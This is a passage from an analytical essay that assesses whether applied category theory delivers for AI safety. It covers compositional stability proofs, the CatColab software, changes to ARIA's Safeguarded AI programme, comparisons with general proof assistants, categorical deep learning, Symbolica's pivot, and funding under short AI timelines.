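The pump's errors add a term of x²/4 for the tank, and the pump's own decay of x² offsets that term and leaves 3x²/4. Capucci and Myers call the allowance for this term the slack. Their rule adds up the slack as components are joined and requires some decay to remain at the end. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the bound guarantees that the tank's error eventually falls to about 0.12 or less. Solving the equations directly gives 0.05, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

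If the pump affects the tank four times as strongly, so that dy/dt = −y + 2x, the proof fails even though the plant is still stable. The pump can now add up to 4x² to the rate of change of the tank's Lyapunov function, which is more than the decrease in the pump's own function can offset. The engineer can rescue the proof by using y²/16 as the tank's Lyapunov function, which reduces that term to x²/4. The composition rule checks whether the chosen functions fit together, but a person or AI system still has to find functions that do.

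The proof can also fail because the loop is actually unstable. Suppose that the tank also affects the pump, with dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x. Each component is stable by itself, but if both errors start out equal, each grows at a rate equal to its own size. Rescaling cannot fix the proof here, because it works only if the product of the two strengths is below 1, and here the product is 4. Control engineers call this requirement a small-gain condition.

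Much of this predates Capucci and Myers, who credit the control theorist Eduardo Sontag with showing that stable systems of this kind compose in sequence. They add a common treatment of ordinary machines, probabilistic decision processes and differential equations, and a second rule that carries a proof from a simplified model back to a detailed one. That rule requires a map that matches the two models' dynamics, so it doesn't apply to a simplified tank model that is only roughly right. The Lyapunov case also doesn't quite fit their general construction, and they had to build its double category by hand, partly because ordinary lenses can't accommodate slack. They leave to future work both practical implementation and specifications about whole histories, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response".

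### CatColab and its users

Topos Institute hopes to make such mathematics usable through its software, CatColab. *CatColab* describes a notebook in which a user chooses a "logic", such as database schemas or biochemical networks, and builds a model in it. The software can then draw the model, simulate it or search it for patterns. In one demonstration, it searches a model of a cap-and-trade scheme for feedback loops.

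Combining models has taken longer than the developers hoped. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) promised that users would "soon" be able to move models between logics. CatColab was still in early alpha in May 2025 (Topos Institute, *Growing the Topos tech team*, 2025). Users could compose notebooks by January 2026 (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.4*, 2026). In July 2026, Cuffaro's *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (2026) still presented the connection to a physics simulator as an integration problem.

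Topos intends CatColab for modellers in science and engineering and sells consulting to help them apply it. It also uses the software to test its own mathematics. The known users are mostly Topos staff and their collaborators, including people who model epidemics. That is normal for a research tool of its age, but it doesn't yet show that outsiders prefer CatColab to the alternatives.

### How the programme changed

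In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled an £18 million track to develop machine-learning systems that would use the programme's tools, and the money went to the toolkit instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also come to think that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant.

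ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann thought a timely international consensus had become less likely, and had shifted the goal to making society more resilient. If dangerous AI is widely available, a gatekeeper around one system gives little protection from the others, whereas verified software can withstand attacks from any of them. Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

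The theory side shrank too. Baez reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that Dalrymple had removed all but a few theory teams from the main project, leaving the removed teams free to do what they wanted. The main project kept the software for programming with categorical concepts, the double operadic theory, and example applications. Myers was originally supposed to integrate every team's formalism, which Baez thought would be a huge job.

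ARIA's *Funded projects* lists eleven active theory projects and seven closed ones. Myers, Capucci and several other category theorists have active projects, as do specialists in more conventional verification. This is compatible with Baez's account, because a team can keep its grant after its work leaves the programme's core. The closed projects include one on the "core representation" for safeguarded AI and another on categorical programming at Glaive, the Glasgow non-profit, though "closed" may only mean that a grant ended as planned.

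Baez also wrote that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were due to produce a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026. There is no public sign that they met the deadline. No Topos Institute post title from June to early November 2026 announces the account, and Nachmany's August talk at the institute's seminar, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026), still cited the 2025 paper for the theory. The account may exist as an internal draft, but outsiders can't yet assess the full framework, and the programme has just over a year left.

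There is also no clear evidence that any funded application depends on the categorical tools. The best-documented application is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, which Ammann's programme features on its website. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. This work is useful but doesn't require a double category. The closest link between the applications and the categorical tools is the programme's investment in Petri nets, which it has tried out on an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a chip factory. Capucci, replying to Baez, called the programme "next-gen control theory" and said that much of the toolkit combines existing things, with the innovation mostly in doing all of it at once.

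Some participants never expected complete success. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a funding proposal from a software lab in the programme, calls failure to achieve all the goals "the likely outcome", though the lab still expects to deliver useful open-source components.

### Could a general-purpose proof assistant do the job?

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Existing ones can express theorems about pumps, Petri nets or neural networks, and AI agents have become very good at using them. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with LLMs*, reports that a single long-running AI workflow, using an existing proof assistant and a standard textbook, formalised about 130,000 lines of topology in roughly two weeks and finished general topology after a few months. Kaliszyk concludes that AI can formalise material on the scale of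 a textbook, but leaves open whether the method generalises.

This result weakens part of the programme's case. Ammann argues that today's proof tools were designed for human users and that large fleets of AI agents need new infrastructure. Such infrastructure might still be faster, but AI has already formalised a textbook's worth of proofs without it. General tools also have the better record in cybersecurity. Ammann's main precedent is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers verified with a general-purpose proof assistant. It withstood attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

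A categorical layer could still help before the proof begins. The topology workflow had a settled target because mathematicians agree on what a topological space is, but there is no such agreement about the right model of a drug supply chain. ARIA SgAI Notebook's *Changing the frame*, by the CatColab team, argues that language models write formal material with little effort but tend to erode the assumptions that keep it coherent. It proposes making users and AI agents work within strict rules that are easy to change.

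Their example uses American flight data in three tables: tickets, the directions of travel on each ticket, and individual flights. Each flight links to a direction and each direction to a ticket, but each flight also links directly to a ticket. The two routes from a flight to its ticket should agree, which is an equation between composites of arrows. The user adds the equation, the software checks it against the data, and the direct link becomes redundant. An AI agent can suggest further rules, and the software rejects any that the data violate. Later, the user asks the agent to put airports in their own table. Given a map from the old arrangement to the new one, the software can work out how to move the data.

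A competent programmer could check the equation in an ordinary database. Changing the arrangement safely is harder, and the theory of maps offers something there that SQL mostly lacks. But category theorists have studied such migrations for about fifteen years, and the CatColab team admits that their earlier software was hard to use even for programmers. The theory also doesn't require a new proof checker. Someone could write the pump-and-tank rule as a library for an existing proof assistant, and AI agents could apply it there. Category theory would then contribute a well-organised library of models and composition rules, which would be useful but much less significant than a successor to Codd's relational model.

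### A proof is only about its model

The pump and tank pass their check because the model has water flowing one way. If the real plant had an unrecorded return pipe and the two components affected each other strongly, the checker would still accept the certificate even though the tank would overflow.

Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare observations with the world model while a system runs, and a backup controller. For the plant, a monitor might notice the pump's flow changing with the water level and hand control to the backup in time. This is sensible engineering, but it works only if the monitor catches the error before it causes damage, and the backup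 needs assumptions of its own. Modellers can also allow for a wide range of possible behaviours instead of one, as ARIA asks its theory teams to do. A wider range makes an omission less likely but also makes it harder to prove that the system meets the specification.

Specifications have a similar problem. An engineer can state a limit on water levels exactly, but nobody has a comparable formula for "don't manipulate the user". In the forum discussion that Moby-Dick started, Baez said that Safeguarded AI is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". Checking an AI system's work against exact instructions could make powerful AI safer to use for tasks that people can specify, whatever the system's own goals are. It doesn't give the system better goals, and it offers little for open-ended work. It also still depends partly on alignment, because AI agents will help write the models and specifications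 that people then have to audit. Ammann lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI agents, which depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

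## Are the critics right that it is abstraction without payoff?

People who call applied category theory abstraction without payoff raise different objections, some stronger than others. One is that it only puts known ideas into new words. Another is that nobody tests the resulting theories. A third is that years of categorical work on neural networks haven't produced a better network.

### New words for old ideas

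Critics on LessWrong often complain that a typical application of category theory only restates something familiar in categorical language. Some are more hopeful and expect applied category theory to become a field in its own right eventually. So far, though, its users have mostly described things after the fact, and nobody can tell whether the descriptions are the right ones until somebody uses them. This is a serious worry, because people usually discover that a definition is wrong when they try to use it.

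*The mythology of category theory*, by Cook, quotes a post by Qiaochu Yuan that makes a related distinction. Yuan thinks category theory is useful for some purposes in some fields, such as simplifying proofs, but he also sees a "mythology of category theory" that he calls "mostly wishful thinking and projection". Cook takes the mythology to be the belief that category theory can deliver specific outputs without specific inputs. For instance, a rule for combining two safety proofs doesn't supply either proof. One of Cook's readers looked for results in category theory as good as the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and found only ways of describing patterns.

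One reply is that trying to put an idea into categorical form catches mistakes, because an idea that won't fit often has something wrong with it. This is plausible, since anyone who tried to make "most likely output" into a functor would find that it doesn't compose. But the benefit goes to the researcher doing the work, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

Baez gave a different reply in October 2025, in the forum discussion that Pierre R started. He finds that the value of applied category theory often lies in software, and that theorems often "merely show that the software makes sense". Ryan Wisnesky, who leads a company that applies category theory to data integration, added that people can often manage without the theory "simply because of human cleverness". Database researchers, for example, studied which logic programming languages are closed under composition without thinking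 of it as category theory. If Baez and Wisnesky are right, whether category theory improves the software matters more than whether a theorem needed it.

### The epidemiology software

The best-known test of Baez's reply is StockFlow, a package for modelling epidemics. Nate Osgood, a Canadian computer scientist, worked on his country's pandemic response and was frustrated that modelling software didn't let experts from different fields combine what they knew. He, Baez and others then built StockFlow, as Wolchover recounts in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*.

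Epidemiologists often draw an outbreak as boxes and arrows. The boxes, called stocks, represent people who are susceptible, infected or recovered, and the arrows represent flows between them. Each diagram translates into a set of differential equations. With three stocks, a modeller needs one infection rate. If she also includes two income groups and whether people are vaccinated, each stock splits into four, making twelve. Each of the four susceptible groups can catch the disease from any of the four infected groups, so she needs sixteen infection rates. Software that builds the large model from small ones can save her from writing all this out by hand, and can carry a correction in a small model over to the large one.

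Baez also told Wolchover that errors are easier to make in conventional software because the number 35 could mean dollars, people or doses. Programmers can check units without category theory, so this is a weaker argument for StockFlow than its ability to combine models.

Osgood's involvement supports Baez's case, since he came to the project with a practical problem. But he has since become one of the developers, and Wolchover reported in March 2026 that StockFlow had "yet to spread among epidemiologists". Osgood teaches it to his students, hoping they will use it. Climate science was one of the first subjects Baez wanted to help with, but he and others told Wolchover that category theorists have made no headway there, partly because existing climate models work well enough even though their parts fit together loosely. StockFlow therefore answers the charge that nobody builds anything, but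 it doesn't yet show that practitioners want what category theorists have built.

Microsoft's LINQ, a feature that lets programmers query data from inside their code, is a better example of adoption. Cook (2020), in *Category theory for programmers made easier*, says that categorical ideas informed its design, although Microsoft never exposed them to users. Cook thinks category theory helps most when it is hidden in this way. That makes its contribution hard to assess, because a good designer might have come up with something similar without it.

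More recently, *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) applied the same approach to AI agents. It describes a "plumbing calculus", a typed language for connecting agents built on large language models. Its types can rule out some badly formed connections before the agents run. Developers already coordinate agents with ordinary code, so the natural test is whether teams of agents connected in Waites's language fail less often on the same tasks.

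### Theory without experiments

In 2025 and 2026, LessWrong users argued about whether agent foundations researchers pay enough attention to evidence. They were discussing abstract theory in general, not category theory in particular. The criticism applies to Cartesian frames or Bayesian lenses only to the extent that the people working on them also pay too little attention to evidence.

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends those habits. Altair, who works in the field, finds it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Existing AI models, in Altair's view, don't display the phenomenon in question. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in the 1930s by thinking about what computing is. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum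 computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

One commenter objected to Altair that researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to study, humans and AI models. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous system. The commenter also questioned the comparison with Turing, because people remember the abstract mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest, and because computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments by Galileo, Einstein and others account for a large share of scientific progress. This is true, but physicists then tested Einstein's conclusions.

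In 2026, critics challenged mathematicians to check whether a language model updates its beliefs in the way one of their theories of agency describes. They argued that mathematicians had spent over a decade on theories that are supposed to hold for any agent, and since 2022 had had machines that can at least imitate agency. Defenders replied that nobody can do empirical work on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that AI systems may invent successors that work quite differently from current models. Others thought we can still learn something about future systems from today's, because developers will probably build on them.

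The defenders are right that no present experiment can settle how a superintelligence would behave. But a current AI agent can be a counterexample to a theory that claims to cover all agents. If the theory is meant only for much more capable agents, its proponents should say which property sets those agents apart, so that others can look for it as models improve. Altair's claim that current models don't show the relevant behaviour has also become harder to defend now that companies sell agents that work on long tasks by themselves.

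Applied category theorists have even less reason to wait to test their work, because the systems they model, such as pumps, epidemics and computer networks, already exist. Even some of the work on agency can be tested today. For example, Garrabrant's factored sets yield conclusions about which of two variables comes first, and someone could check these on data where the order is known.

### Categorical deep learning

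Machine learning offers a harder test, because engineers there compare designs on shared benchmarks. A layer of a neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Designers often want a layer to be equivariant, which means that it respects a symmetry. For example, if a photograph shifts to the left, the output of a layer that detects edges should also shift to the left and otherwise stay the same.

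The smallest example has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. A linear layer with four weights sends them to

(a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂)

Suppose swapping the two input pixels should swap the layer's outputs. Swapping first, then applying the layer, gives (a·x₂ + b·x₁, c·x₂ + d·x₁). Applying the layer first, then swapping, gives (c·x₁ + d·x₂, a·x₁ + b·x₂). The two results agree for every input only if a = d and b = c, so the layer has two free weights instead of four. For example, with a = 2 and b = 1, the layer maps (3, 5) to (11, 13) and (5, 3) to (13, 11).

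*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) treats equivariance as a special case of a more general idea. Let G contain two instructions, e for "do nothing" and s for "swap". For any set X, let M(X) be the set of pairs (g, x), where g is an instruction not yet carried out and x is the item it applies to. M is a functor from sets to sets, and it becomes a monad when we add two maps. One attaches e to an item, taking x to (e, x). The other merges two instructions, taking (g, (h, x)) to (gh, x), so two swaps become "do nothing".

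An algebra for this monad is a set A with a map α from M(A) to A that carries the instructions out. For the pixels, α(s, (x₁, x₂)) = (x₂, x₁). The map must obey two laws: carrying out e changes nothing, and carrying out h and then g has the same effect as carrying out gh. If B is another set with such a map β, then a map of algebras from A to B is a function f that satisfies

f(α(g, x)) = β(g, f(x))

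We carry out the instruction before applying f on the left, and after applying f on the right. When g is the swap and f is the layer, this is the condition that forced a = d and b = c.

For the two pixels, then, the monad adds nothing to the algebra a student could do by hand. The gain is that one can replace M with something that doesn't come from a symmetry. Take lists. Adding an item to a list changes the list, so it isn't a symmetry, but a similar definition still works. Choose a starting value r₀ and a rule r₁ that combines an item with the result so far. A map of algebras is then a function f with

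f(empty list) = r₀  and  f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t))

If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, f adds up the list. If r₁ is a trained function, f is a simple recurrent neural network, which applies the same function to each item in turn. To handle the weights, Gavranović and colleagues use a setting where every map has its own parameters. They prove that in this setting the laws of an algebra yield operations for copying and discarding weights. This gives a principled account of weight tying, the use of the same weights in several places.

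The theory from Gavranović and colleagues elegantly explains something engineers already did. They hope for much more, including networks that can learn only well-typed functions or valid arguments, and they call their approach the right path to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI". Their evidence is that the theory recovers known designs, and they offer no new design that outperforms the alternatives.

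Later work has extended the theory. In *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, Maruyama (2025) proves that a broad class of networks can approximate any continuous equivariant map as closely as one likes, and the result covers ordered sets and graphs as well as symmetries. The theorem shows that such approximations exist, but not that training will find them. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) builds network designs from logical theories. Neither paper shows that the resulting networks perform better in practice.

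Efficiency may be the most promising route to a practical gain. *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024) uses diagrams to reason about how data moves through a chip's memory, which often limits how fast a model runs. Researchers developed FlashAttention, a fast way to compute a central step in language models, without needing category theory. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) applies a similar algebraic approach to software for building models. If work like this produces faster code than specialists write by other means, the gain will be real and easy to measure.

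There is no clear example yet of an architecture or benchmark gain that researchers owe to categorical deep learning and couldn't have found without it. Geometric deep learning is a fair standard for comparison. It began partly by explaining old designs such as the convolutional layer, but its users went on to build layers for spheres and meshes, and successful software libraries. In the discussion that Pierre R started, James Deikun defended the categorical approach by pointing out that hardly any theory of any kind applies to the AI that people actually use. The lack of results is therefore weak evidence that category theory can't help, though it is still a reason to doubt grand claims for it.

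### What happened at Symbolica

Symbolica has bet more openly on the idea than any other company. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded it to work on symbolic reasoning, with $2 million in seed money. His original plan used hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. The company then turned to categorical deep learning, and investors including Vinod Khosla put in about $30 million more. Morgan told VentureBeat that Symbolica was building "a description of how to generate architectures".

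Symbolica's investors were backing more than category theory. Fortune (2024) called the investment a bet on Morgan himself, who then led a team of 16. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, the company's research leads Paul Lessard and Bruno Gavranović wrote that the engineering team's separate work on a language model had also helped persuade investors. Another participant bet against commercial success, citing the "bitter lesson" that general learning methods with more computing power tend to beat structure designed by people. Someone else replied that Symbolica's systems would also learn, so the lesson might not apply if those systems scaled.

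Baez says Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. Lessard and Gavranović had written that the hypergraph plan had proved unviable. Baez says that after continued disagreements Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements keep them from discussing it in public, so outsiders can't tell how much the split had to do with results.

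The company now sells tools for building AI agents. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that a 350-line Python agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 85% on a set of abstract puzzles. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36% on a newer test of unfamiliar games, for $1,005. The same model without Symbolica's framework scored 0.25% and cost $8,900. These gains are impressive, but Symbolica doesn't credit them to category theory, and they depend on the kind of language model the company once set out to replace. This history doesn't refute categorical deep learning, but the idea's best-funded commercial trial ended without a public result in its favour.

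### Slow work and short timelines

Even a theory that would eventually succeed can arrive too late. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a category theorist in the Safeguarded AI programme, told Wolchover that when he and his colleagues offer to rebuild a model on better principles, people ask how long it will take. "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits", he said. If AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years, much of that work may never bring any benefit.

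Suppose a theory needs six more years, and there is a one in four chance of having that long. If the theory costs the same as safety work that helps immediately, and is equally likely to succeed, it has to be four times as valuable to be worth choosing. Dalrymple redirected Safeguarded AI's money when frontier models improved faster than he expected, which shows that such calculations already affect funding.

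Defenders of foundational work dispute the comparison. They doubt that studying current models will help much with superintelligence, so they would value that research at close to zero and prefer a one in four chance of something useful. Some also want governments to halt AI development until researchers understand how to make it safe. A long enough halt would give theorists the time they need, and a theory might help governments decide when to end the halt. But both arguments depend on the theory addressing the right problem, and a shortage of time doesn't make that more likely.

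AI may also shorten the six years. If AI agents can formalise a textbook in months, people can spend their time choosing definitions and leave most of the proving to machines. This is probably the best argument for continuing, since category theorists say they are good at choosing definitions. But AI systems may soon do that well too, and then little would be lost by waiting. The same systems will speed up the development of more dangerous AI, so faster mathematics doesn't guarantee that the theory will be ready in time.

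Applied category theory probably diverts money from other AI safety research more than it diverts people. Many applied category theorists came from pure mathematics or physics and might never have worked on AI safety otherwise. In 2025 Baez wrote that they were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is", which suggests that some would otherwise take commercial AI jobs. Grants are easier to redirect. A funder who expects powerful AI within a few years should favour category theory whose usefulness can be shown within months, such as a library of composition rules for an existing proof assistant, or a trial of Waites's language against ordinary code. A new general theory of agency makes more sense for a funder who expects AI to advance more slowly, or who has a specific plan for getting AI to do most of the work.
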